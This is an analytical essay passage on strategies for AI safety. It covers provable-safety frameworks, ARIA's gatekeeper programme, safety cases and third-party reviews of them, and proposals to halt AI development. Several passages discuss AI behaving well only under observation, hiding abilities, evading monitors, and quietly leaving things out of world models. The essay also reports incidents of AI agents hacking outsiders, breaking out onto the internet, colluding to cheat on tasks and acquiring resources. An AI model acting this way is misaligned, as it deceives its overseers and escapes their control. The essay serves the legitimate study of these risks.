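Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect the world model to stay accurate forever. They want a monitor that compares incoming data with the model while the system is running, and a simpler backup controller that takes over if the two don't match. Switching the AI off isn't always safe, since something still has to steer a moving car or balance a power grid. The backup can be less efficient because its job is to get the system to a safe state.

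They also suggest certifying the AI for a limited time. If a world model has at most a probability δ of going wrong at each step, it stays right for n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in 10,000 and the grid controller acts every five minutes, the model has at least a 97 per cent chance of staying right for a day, but the guaranteed minimum for a year is only about one in 37,000. Renewing the certificate every day helps only if somebody also keeps correcting the model, because a new proof based on an outdated model would carry over its mistakes.

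Critics say the world is too complicated for this approach to work. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so people can examine them. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need a fairly predictable world, and such a world should be possible to model. The first reply seems right to me but limited, because writing down an assumption makes it easier to criticise without making it more likely to be true. The second is weaker, because a safety model has to cover every plan the AI might try, while an attacker needs only one that works.

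### Degrees of assurance

The paper grades each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
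| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks supplying some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, also using the AI's internal states |
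| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 together |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

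Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 6 search would cover everything if it ran forever, but after a week it may have missed almost anything.

The parts also depend on each other. A level 9 proof based on a level 1 simulator proves something only about the simulator. Level 5 world models cover every possible world, but few useful properties hold in all of them. A program can sort correctly in any world, but no grid policy can prevent blackouts if all the power stations explode. The paper therefore allows mixtures, with strict models for sensors and looser ones for people.

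The framework doesn't require a level 7 specification, which would be something like friendliness written out in full. The grid needs only level 3. This is the biggest practical difference from Yudkowsky's plan, but a certificate for one job is no use for another. An AI that does many jobs needs many specifications, or a much broader one that is harder to write.

The paper suggests that although a company has to test each new AI it builds, each new system should be cheaper to verify once people have good specifications and automatic methods of proof. That could well happen for grid controllers, which keep doing much the same job. It seems less likely for general AI, because new abilities bring new ways to cause harm.

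### Building up in stages

Writing all these models, specifications and proofs would take an enormous amount of skilled work, and proponents expect AI to do much of it. They therefore need powerful AI to make powerful AI safe. The slides for *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) call this a conundrum and propose working in stages, where each system is limited enough to be safe and designs the next.

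Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compares developing safe AI in stages to building a stone arch. A half-built arch would collapse on its own, so builders support it with a wooden frame, which they remove once the arch is complete. The early AI systems would be the frame. Each would be provably safe and would help build a more powerful successor and prove it safe. They would also help people model human values and forms of government.

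The first specifications would be fairly simple. An early system might run only on certain hardware, use no more than its share of resources, and never copy or improve itself without control. These rules mostly concern the computer. In 2015 Omohundro wrote that specifications for later systems, which act directly on the world, would be harder, and he left them for another time. The arch comparison is a bit generous, because builders know what a finished arch looks like before they put up the frame, whereas this plan needs the early systems to help work out what the later ones should be.

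Dalrymple and colleagues describe a possible early stage in more detail. They would train an AI only on mathematics and computer science, let it communicate only with a proof checker, and allow it only to add to a library of proved facts. It would know little about the outside world and have no way to act on it. Such an AI could provide proofs for other people's specifications without anyone having to trust it, but it would be little help in judging whether a world model had left out storms.

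### ARIA's attempt to build it

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published its first plan in February 2024. ARIA (2024) announced £59 million for the programme over four years.

The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of what another AI would do and keeps that AI within agreed limits. Three components, all adapted from leading AI models, would help experts write world models and specifications, search for proofs, and train an easily verified version of the AI, respectively. A separate, formally verified program would check the proofs. Dalrymple aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4 and verifiers at levels 7 to 9, so the bottom of the range was below what the 2024 paper says strong guarantees need.

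Dalrymple wanted to show that a gatekeeper could work in at least one valuable field, such as running a power grid or planning clinical trials, and hoped the result would change international politics. The argument used a simplified model of the choices facing rival countries, with assumed figures. In the model, countries would have good reason to agree to use superhuman AI only inside verified systems if the verified route took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5 per cent of the profit from unrestricted AI along the way. People were assumed to expect 30 years and 3 per cent, but a successful programme might change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent.

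According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA planned to award £18 million to one non-profit for the machine-learning work. ARIA cancelled the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading models had repeatedly beaten expectations, so many of the abilities the money would have paid for now seemed likely to arrive anyway. ARIA decided instead to build a broader set of tools for modelling and proof, which those models could use.

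In 2026, ARIA also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids, and made cybersecurity the main focus of its work on applications. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. The new thesis, which Ammann published in May, moves the £18 million to the tools. It also describes timely international agreement on a gatekeeper as having become "less likely", so ARIA now aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

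None of this is much evidence about whether a gatekeeper is feasible. ARIA cancelled the award before any team had started the main work, so nobody has tested whether the whole system can be built and made to work. Faster AI progress makes it easier to find proofs but leaves less time for everything else, and the political case depended on rival countries being willing to wait. A safe method that takes 13 years may come too late even if it is sound.

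The move to cybersecurity changes what the programme can find out. A specification for a firewall or a login system needs some assumptions about attackers, but no model of the weather or the human body. If the eight projects succeed, they will be good evidence that AI can produce proofs for real software, but weaker evidence that anyone can build trustworthy world models. The first round of physical projects, which ARIA allowed to finish, may still provide some evidence about world models. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

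ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives another reason for the change, which is a bigger problem for the original plan. It says that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can restrain only the AI that somebody puts behind it, and anyone who can download a dangerous model can run it without a gatekeeper.

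Ammann also leaves open how far the method depends on the AI being trustworthy. The thesis assumes that people can get a lot of help from AI without trusting it blindly, but says that the amount still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. A checker can catch a bad proof whatever the AI's motives, but not an AI that helps to write the world model and quietly leaves out the storm. People have to find that omission themselves, in models that may be far larger than any they have audited before.

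## The case for making imperfect systems safer step by step

Companies are already selling AI that nobody has proved safe, and no gatekeeper is ready to restrain it. Some researchers therefore want safety work to start from the systems people are building, and would settle for making each one less dangerous than it would otherwise be.

Joshua Fox and Sotala had made this case by January 2013, in their critique of the Singularity Institute. They granted that the institute led on theory, because almost nobody else was working on it, but they saw no reason to think it would lead on building general AI. The designs they could examine, such as Goertzel's OpenCog, were big, messy systems that combined many techniques in ways that might surprise their makers. They expected a team free to use whatever worked to finish first, because it wouldn't have to wait for a theory. Safety research that applied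 only to the institute's own design would then not help make the first general AI safe.

They also argued that a proof about a design wouldn't carry over to the system built from it. They compared the design to AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfectly intelligent agent that would need unlimited computing power. AIXI's supporters had run only toy versions, which depart from the theory to fit on a real computer. A Friendly AI would need similar shortcuts, and a theorem about the ideal design might not hold once they were added. The proof might also be wrong. Even the institute would therefore need the backup protections that a messier system needs. This is the most convincing part of their argument, because it applies even if the institute builds its AI first. Someone answering for the institute in the comments more or less accepted it, writing that "100% proofs of Friendliness aren't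 possible" and that safety would need several layers.

### Ten per cent against sixteen

Fox and Sotala compare two plans. One has a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety. The other has a 40 per cent chance of achieving measures that are only 40 per cent safe. If "40 per cent safe" means a 40 per cent chance of a good outcome, the second plan's overall chance is 0.40 × 0.40, or 16 per cent, which makes it better than the first.

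The figures were illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how well the imperfect measures work. If those measures succeeded 25 per cent of the time instead of 40, the two plans would be equal. Fox and Sotala also accepted that if general AI were certain to go straight into an intelligence explosion, a proof would be worth pursuing however poor its chances.

Suppose the imperfect measures have a 40 per cent chance of working if AI improves gradually and no chance if it explodes, while the proof's chances stay at 10 per cent either way. If the probability of an explosion is h, the imperfect plan is worth 0.16 × (1 − h), which falls below the proof's 0.10 once h passes 37.5 per cent. The imperfect plan is therefore better only if gradual progress is a good deal more likely than not. Fox and Sotala suggested that when people at the institute felt 99 per cent sure of something like an explosion,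 they should be about 70 per cent sure. Even at 70 per cent, the imperfect plan is worth only 0.048, less than half as much as the proof.

Their other argument, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that people can do both kinds of work at once. The teams building messy systems might be best placed to develop protections for them, while the institute concentrated on theory and passed on whatever insights it could.

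Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the 40 per cent was an illusion. He had seen plenty of ideas that their inventors thought might have a 40 per cent chance of working, but that he knew had none. He thought people who are content with 40 per cent never examine the problem in enough detail to find the flaw, and so never learn that "your doom probability is not 60% but ~1". In his view, the risk was that high partly because small risks add up over many self-modifications. He advised people to pick one part of the problem and solve it in a way that let them know they had solved it.

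This is a good warning about untested guesses, but it applies to both plans. Nobody had written the friendliness proof either, so nobody had found its flaws. The 10 per cent estimate therefore had no better basis than the 40 per cent estimate.

Yudkowsky saw some use for extra checks, because an alarm might reveal that the whole approach was failing, early enough for people to abandon it. But he considered it suicidal to detect a problem, correct it and announce that the AI was back on track. Another commenter defended using many imperfect layers, because an AI would have to get past all of them. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and they fail independently, only 0.1 per cent get past all three. If they all have the same blind spot, 10 per cent still do. A critic expected an AI much cleverer than people to find such a blind spot. That is a serious problem for layers,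 although overlapping failures also weaken the argument that proof is needed because risks of failure compound.

### What evidence could decide it

Researchers could record how likely they think each safety measure is to hold, then have other people, or a stronger AI, try to defeat it. If measures rated at 40 per cent hold 40 per cent of the time, and the tests are independent, the chance that ten in a row fail is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Ten straight failures would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Four successes out of ten would be weaker evidence for Fox and Sotala's view, because a measure that holds against today's AI may not hold against a far more capable one.

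Fox and Sotala hoped for a period in which AI was capable enough for people to learn from but not yet capable enough to kill everyone. That period seems to have arrived, since today's models do a lot of skilled work and people can still test, retrain and withdraw them. But rapid progress could end it fairly soon. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, has examined whether Anthropic's models could speed up AI research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

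### Learning from real systems

Goertzel thought theorists couldn't work out AI safety in advance. In his 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, he expected a good theory of AI ethics to come from combining ideas with data from early general AI systems. He and Joel Pitt later recommended keeping people closely involved in the first rounds of AI self-improvement.

Events have supported him in one respect. Much of the institute's theory was about agents with an explicit goal that somebody could write down and reason about, but no line of code contains the aims of today's neural networks. A theorist in 2010 could hardly have known which properties of such networks would matter, whereas people who have the networks can study them to find out.

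But experiments are less informative when the subject can work out what the experimenter wants. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, an introduction from MIRI's blog, warns that an AI could choose its behaviour to pass its programmers' inspections. Goertzel's method works best on systems too limited to do this, and it's unclear how well findings from those systems apply to more capable ones.

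Karnofsky raised a different objection in 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, an essay explaining why GiveWell had no plans to recommend the institute to donors. He thought that an AI built to pursue a "Friendly" goal would be extraordinarily dangerous even if experts had designed it with great care, because a single mistake could be fatal. He preferred what he called tool AI, such as Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. A much more powerful AI could likewise work out a plan, explain it and leave the decision to people. Karnofsky complained that the institute had neglected this option.

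Yudkowsky replied later that year that the option was much less simple than it sounded. A driver can check a route at a glance, but nobody can check a plan with thousands of unfamiliar steps. The AI would have to pick out the few consequences worth mentioning. To do that well, it would need an accurate model of what people care about, which is a large part of the Friendly AI problem. He also thought that judging whether a proposed tool was safe would require Friendly AI expertise.

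His point about checking has held up well, since people already struggle to review everything AI writes. Karnofsky was right that systems which only give answers are easier to control. But customers often want the work done, not just described, so companies have since built agents that act on their own.

Those agents have had real accidents, which a step-by-step approach should be able to learn from, but people disagree about what the accidents mean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety. One is about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress after its model Claude had hacked outsiders. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals (goals that differ from what the developers intended), but it later backed away from that explanation. Amodei agreed that the company could have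 handled this better. Correcting the setup solves the problem if the cause was a misconfiguration, but only hides it if the goals were at fault, which is the mistake Yudkowsky warned about.

### Safety cases

The approach now has a standard form, the safety case, which comes from other dangerous industries. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI becomes more complex in ways that are hard to foresee with each new level of ability, so the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match.

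The evidence in a safety case only has to make a claim likely, and experts have to judge whether it does, whereas each step of a proof must have a true conclusion if its premises are true. New evidence can overturn a safety case even if nobody made a mistake in reasoning. A valid proof stays valid, though one of its assumptions may turn out to be false.

A safety case can cover things nobody knows how to specify, such as whether an AI is hiding its abilities, and it can also include proofs. For a power grid, the case might combine a verifier's proof about the controller with weather records showing how often storms bring down two power stations at once.

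Anthropic has published several documents of this kind. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Karnofsky was one of its four authors.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims about what the models can do, what they are inclined to do, and whether the company's safeguards would prevent harm. One claim is that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four separate arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to cause trouble, the training the models actually received, and its tests of their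 alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Combining weaker evidence like this is reasonable, but the result depends on how much the evidence overlaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hidden misalignment starts out as likely as not, and each argument for safety cuts the odds of it to a third. Four independent arguments bring the odds down to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2 per cent. If all four would look equally good for a model that had learned to behave well only when people were watching, they count as one argument, and the probability is 25 per cent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

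METR (2026) had raised the same worry in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is sensible evidence about Opus 4.6 but poor evidence about a more capable successor, which could do things that Opus 4.6 never had the chance to do.

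METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), makes this weakness much clearer. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

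The review was fairly light because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

The argument that AI models are safe because their abilities are limited gets weaker with every new model, and companies are spending enormous sums to make models more capable. The July models don't test the disagreement between Fox and Yudkowsky very well. They seem to have been safe mostly because they couldn't do enough harm, so their record is little evidence of how often imperfect protections would hold against an AI that could.

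OpenAI has since made safety cases part of its own procedures. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company's protections include isolated training environments, monitoring of what models do, and a way to halt them quickly. It is also letting outsiders examine these protections, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first assessors. Outsiders working inside the company should be able to find problems that wouldn't show up in a written report, though they still depend on OpenAI for access.

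A safety case restrains a company only if the company will stop when the case isn't good enough. Calvin complains that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. He argues more broadly that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that it could do this much less effectively from behind. This applies Fox and Sotala's point about speed to business strategy. But a company that has to stay in front to have any influence has a strong reason to accept a weak safety case, especially when a rival is about to release something better.

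## The case for building neither yet

A company that won't stop when its own safety case is weak might stop if governments stopped its rivals too. MIRI now wants roughly this kind of halt. On its website, MIRI says that extinction from AI is a real possibility and that the only reasonable response is "to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves alignment, the problem of giving a very capable AI the aims its makers intend. The halt would also apply to projects trying to build Friendly AI, because MIRI doesn't think anyone knows how to build it.

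Some people argue for a ban because they think certain theorems show that safe superintelligence is impossible. MIRI instead gave up its plan to build friendly AI first mainly because its own research went badly and time seemed to be running out, though Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had criticised the plan for years.

### How MIRI changed its mind

In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2017) explained its strategy by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity would need a stable period to work out what it wanted, so somebody would first have to end the period in which one careless project could cause a catastrophe. That would take new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get it in time was a task AI, a powerful AI built for limited jobs, in this case automating a small set of science and engineering tasks. Its builders should give it only the abilities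 those tasks required, since every extra ability would make it harder to align. They would also need a big enough lead to spend a lot of time on safety.

This was already much less ambitious than the original plan, because the first AI only had to buy time, not look after human good in general. MIRI wanted developers who could say what every part of the system was doing and "explicitly state and check all of the basic assumptions" behind their belief that it was safe, but it didn't ask for a formal proof. It didn't think any existing project met its conditions. In a follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, MIRI corrected readers who had taken all this for its own plan. It had been describing what it would be least surprised to see if things went well, and it wasn't trying to develop general AI itself.

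Somebody still had to find a kind of AI that people could understand this well. From 2017, MIRI looked for one that didn't depend on gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small adjustments. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

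MIRI never published most of this work, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone else would have failed for the same reasons. A commenter on a later announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approaches to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. This is a good reason to doubt that alignment is unsolvable, but MIRI's argument requires only that it remain unsolved until somebody builds a superintelligence. AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, which might speed up the research. It would help more if MIRI had been short of proofs, but MIRI seems to have lacked a design worth proving things about.

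In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI called it very unlikely that alignment research would move fast enough to prevent human extinction. Its new priority was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had previously put more hope in a technical solution because such an agreement seemed so hard to get. By 2024 it had less hope in a technical solution, and after the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it expected. It still described its policy work as "very unlikely to save us", and preferred it only because every other plan looked worse.

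MIRI staff member Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI had more to offer in research, especially technical work that regulators could use. She also expected more from influencing decisions inside AI companies than from any major regulation in the next one to three years.

MIRI wants a temporary halt, though it could be a long one. Its *2024 Communications Strategy* says that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic, and that MIRI wants humanity to build it once people know how to do so safely. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described MIRI's aim as slowing frontier AI "for a very long time". MIRI once hoped to prove a design safe. By June 2026, when its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a new channel for AI news and analysis, it was putting much of its effort into persuading the public and writing policy papers.

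### Danger without a demand for proof

On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not asking for provably safe AI. They think a proof of safety is probably impossible, and they doubt it would be worthwhile. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, and their complaint is about that danger rather than a failure to rule out some small remaining risk, which they liken to a faulty seat belt.

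Yudkowsky and Soares do not demand a proof of safety, so they can fairly reject the charge that they want impossible certainty. But they have to establish more than someone who only points out that no such proof exists. They have to show that a superintelligence built with present methods would very probably kill everyone, and if they are wrong about that risk, the case for an immediate halt is much weaker.

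Suppose that other dangers, such as pandemics, carry a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and that a safe superintelligence would remove them. A 20-year halt then adds about 2 per cent of extinction risk. If AI built today would have a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone, and waiting would cut that to 10 per cent, the halt is worth it. If waiting would only cut the risk from 3 per cent to 1, the halt adds about as much risk as it removes, and people go without AI's benefits for 20 years.

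*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) points to events at OpenAI in the year after the original book came out. AI agents inside the company began breaking loose in May 2026 and soon reached the internet, and by July agents were hacking other companies. They worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. OpenAI gave no public account until the end of July, and in August people learned that things had been much worse than that account implied.

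That is strong evidence that a company can train agents to do things it never intended and be slow to admit it. It's weaker evidence that the same fault in a superintelligence would kill everyone, because these agents weren't powerful enough to stop people from shutting them down. That claim still depends largely on the older argument about competition for resources.

### Deciding when to start again

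Anyone who wants a halt without demanding a proof needs another test for when to end it. The best-known test comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement's signers, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers would do so safely and controllably.

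The second condition is public agreement, which a proof of friendliness doesn't provide. A small team with a perfect proof would still be imposing its AI on everyone else, and mathematicians have no special standing to decide whether people should want it. But the signers didn't say whether the public must agree in every country or only in those building the AI.

The scientific condition is vague. The statement doesn't specify how safe is safe enough, so even if every expert put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, their agreement wouldn't settle whether the condition had been met. It also doesn't define who counts as an expert. Many of the people who know most about the leading models work for companies that want to sell them, and a panel that excluded them would know a good deal less.

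MIRI's conditions are no easier to apply. In 2024 it wanted a halt until humanity's knowledge had "drastically changed" and people could keep the systems away from malicious or careless users. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would continue the halt until AI development can proceed without risks such as extinction and misuse. Taken literally, this condition is stricter than requiring proof, since even a system proven friendly would carry some risk.

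The 2017 test seems the most usable of these. Inspectors could go through the developers' account of their system part by part, as security experts do with software, and find the parts the developers couldn't explain. Today's neural networks would fail, because their developers can explain only a little of what happens inside them. But a system could pass and still be dangerous if the inspectors missed something.

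MIRI conceded in 2024 that regulators might find it hard to tell when it was safe to go ahead. Soares suggested avoiding the problem by making people cleverer, or by copying human brains into software, instead of building general AI from scratch. He thought these approaches were far less risky and that success would be easier to recognise. He and Yudkowsky believe that people shouldn't attempt alignment with their present abilities, and should leave it to enhanced successors. Waiting for those successors could easily take decades, which makes the halt harder to maintain.

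The philosopher William MacAskill prefers to keep the choice open. In a discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that the option to slow AI down later would be "extremely valuable", and contrasts this with the book's call for an immediate global halt. As a similar fallback, MIRI has asked governments to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decide they must. Governments could build one without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. But someone would still have to decide when to use it, probably in a hurry and with companies insisting that their latest model is safe.

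### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

The main objection to a halt is that a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce, as the Singularity Institute itself said in 2010. MIRI hasn't really answered this. In 2024 it still called the difficulty of enforcement obvious, and it changed its strategy partly because the alternative now looked even less promising.

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks people worried about AI dismissed the idea of slowing it down much too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) pokes fun at people who spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good "godlike super-AI", then rejected a slowdown as unrealistic because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She wants them to be equally ambitious about both, and gives many examples of people holding back valuable technology. US regulators banned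 human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or genetic modification of babies, even without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

Grace's examples show that people don't inevitably build whatever is valuable. They are less reassuring about whether a halt to AI would hold, because the world could survive violations of the rules in those examples. Governments can still prevent a second gene-edited baby after the first is born, but a single superintelligence might stop them from preventing another. AI also already has huge companies and many customers behind it, which human cloning never had.

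She argues more convincingly that an AI that would kill everyone is useless to its builders, so a government that understood this would have no reason to race to build one. How much this helps depends on how likely governments think a catastrophe is.

In a model with invented payoffs, two rival countries each decide whether to build superintelligence. A country gets 100 points if neither builds it, 150 if it builds it first and everyone survives, 50 if its rival builds it first and everyone survives, and 0 if the AI kills everyone. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The probability that the AI kills everyone is p, whether one country builds it or both do.

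If the rival is racing, racing is worth 100 × (1 − p) points and halting only 50 × (1 − p), so racing is always better. If the rival has halted, racing is worth 150 × (1 − p) points and halting is worth 100, so halting is better once p is above a third. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does if p is below a third, but if p is higher, it does better by halting when it is confident enough that the other will halt too.

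| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | How confident a country must be that its rival will halt |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | No amount of confidence is enough |
| 40 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 90 per cent | About 6 per cent |

This explains why MIRI cares so much about convincing officials. It expects officials to pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. A government that thinks the risk is 90 per cent needs little trust in its rival to refrain from racing, while one that thinks it's 20 per cent would have to face penalties for racing or expect much less from winning.

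Governments that agree to wait need ways to check on each other. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, prohibit dangerous research and track AI chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the proposal, has also published a reply to the objection that countries would cheat by running covert projects.

Inspectors could look for the big data centres that leading models need, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. If they cut the amount to a third each year, then after five years a project would need less than half a per cent of what it needs today, and could fall below a limit set now. A treaty therefore has to restrict research as well, and a few people with a good idea are much harder to find than a data centre. Stopping training while chip production continues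 creates another problem. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, the first project after a five-year halt could use 32 times as much computing power as before, and might cause the sort of jump in capability that the halt was meant to avoid.

A gradual slowdown might avoid the jump. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the forecaster Thomas Larsen describes a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and companies in several countries would scale up slowly. This would let people learn from each new system, and governments might accept it more readily than a ban. It could be harder to police than a ban, though, because inspectors would have to judge whether permitted projects were moving too fast, not just whether forbidden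 ones existed.

### Attempts in late 2026

Calls for restraint grew much stronger in September 2026. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. According to MIRI, over a thousand employees joined these calls. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means* (2026) refers to new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Companies face much the same problem as the two countries, since each has a reason to carry on unless it trusts the others to slow down.

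World leaders took up the subject at the UN later that month. Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions. His colleague Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wanted immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to improve AI. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to ban superintelligence now rather than wait for "another warning shot".

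Governments have agreed on much less than this. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. MIRI has compiled Chinese statements since 2017 as evidence that China is willing to engage on AI governance, but willingness to talk is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors into data centres. Later in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

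Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals from members of the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three would halt work on superintelligence. They would give the US government part of the off switch that MIRI asked for, but no power over projects in countries that don't cooperate.

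## Can friendliness be written as a specification?

To prove that an AI is friendly, researchers need an exact statement of what "friendly" means. People who want to halt AI until it is safe haven't defined "safe" exactly, though a political campaign can continue for a while without an exact definition. The most ambitious specification would cover human good as a whole. A narrower one would describe a single property of the AI, such as accepting correction, and another would list effects that the AI must never cause.

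### Human good as a whole

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known attempt to say what a Friendly AI should aim for. Yudkowsky first distinguishes what people choose from what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would obey him without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

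The AI would predict what each person would want if they knew more and could think faster or better. It would also account for the kind of person they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his decision once the hatred faded. Killing Steve would not be part of Fred's volition. The AI would also have to predict how people would change by living and arguing with one another. It would act where the resulting wishes agreed and leave options open where they didn't. People's volition could also determine which of their desires should count, and could even change the procedure itself.

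Yudkowsky adds rough measures of how far to trust the result. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's volition is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard the volition would be to explain to the person as they are now. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there is too much spread and muddle, it should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

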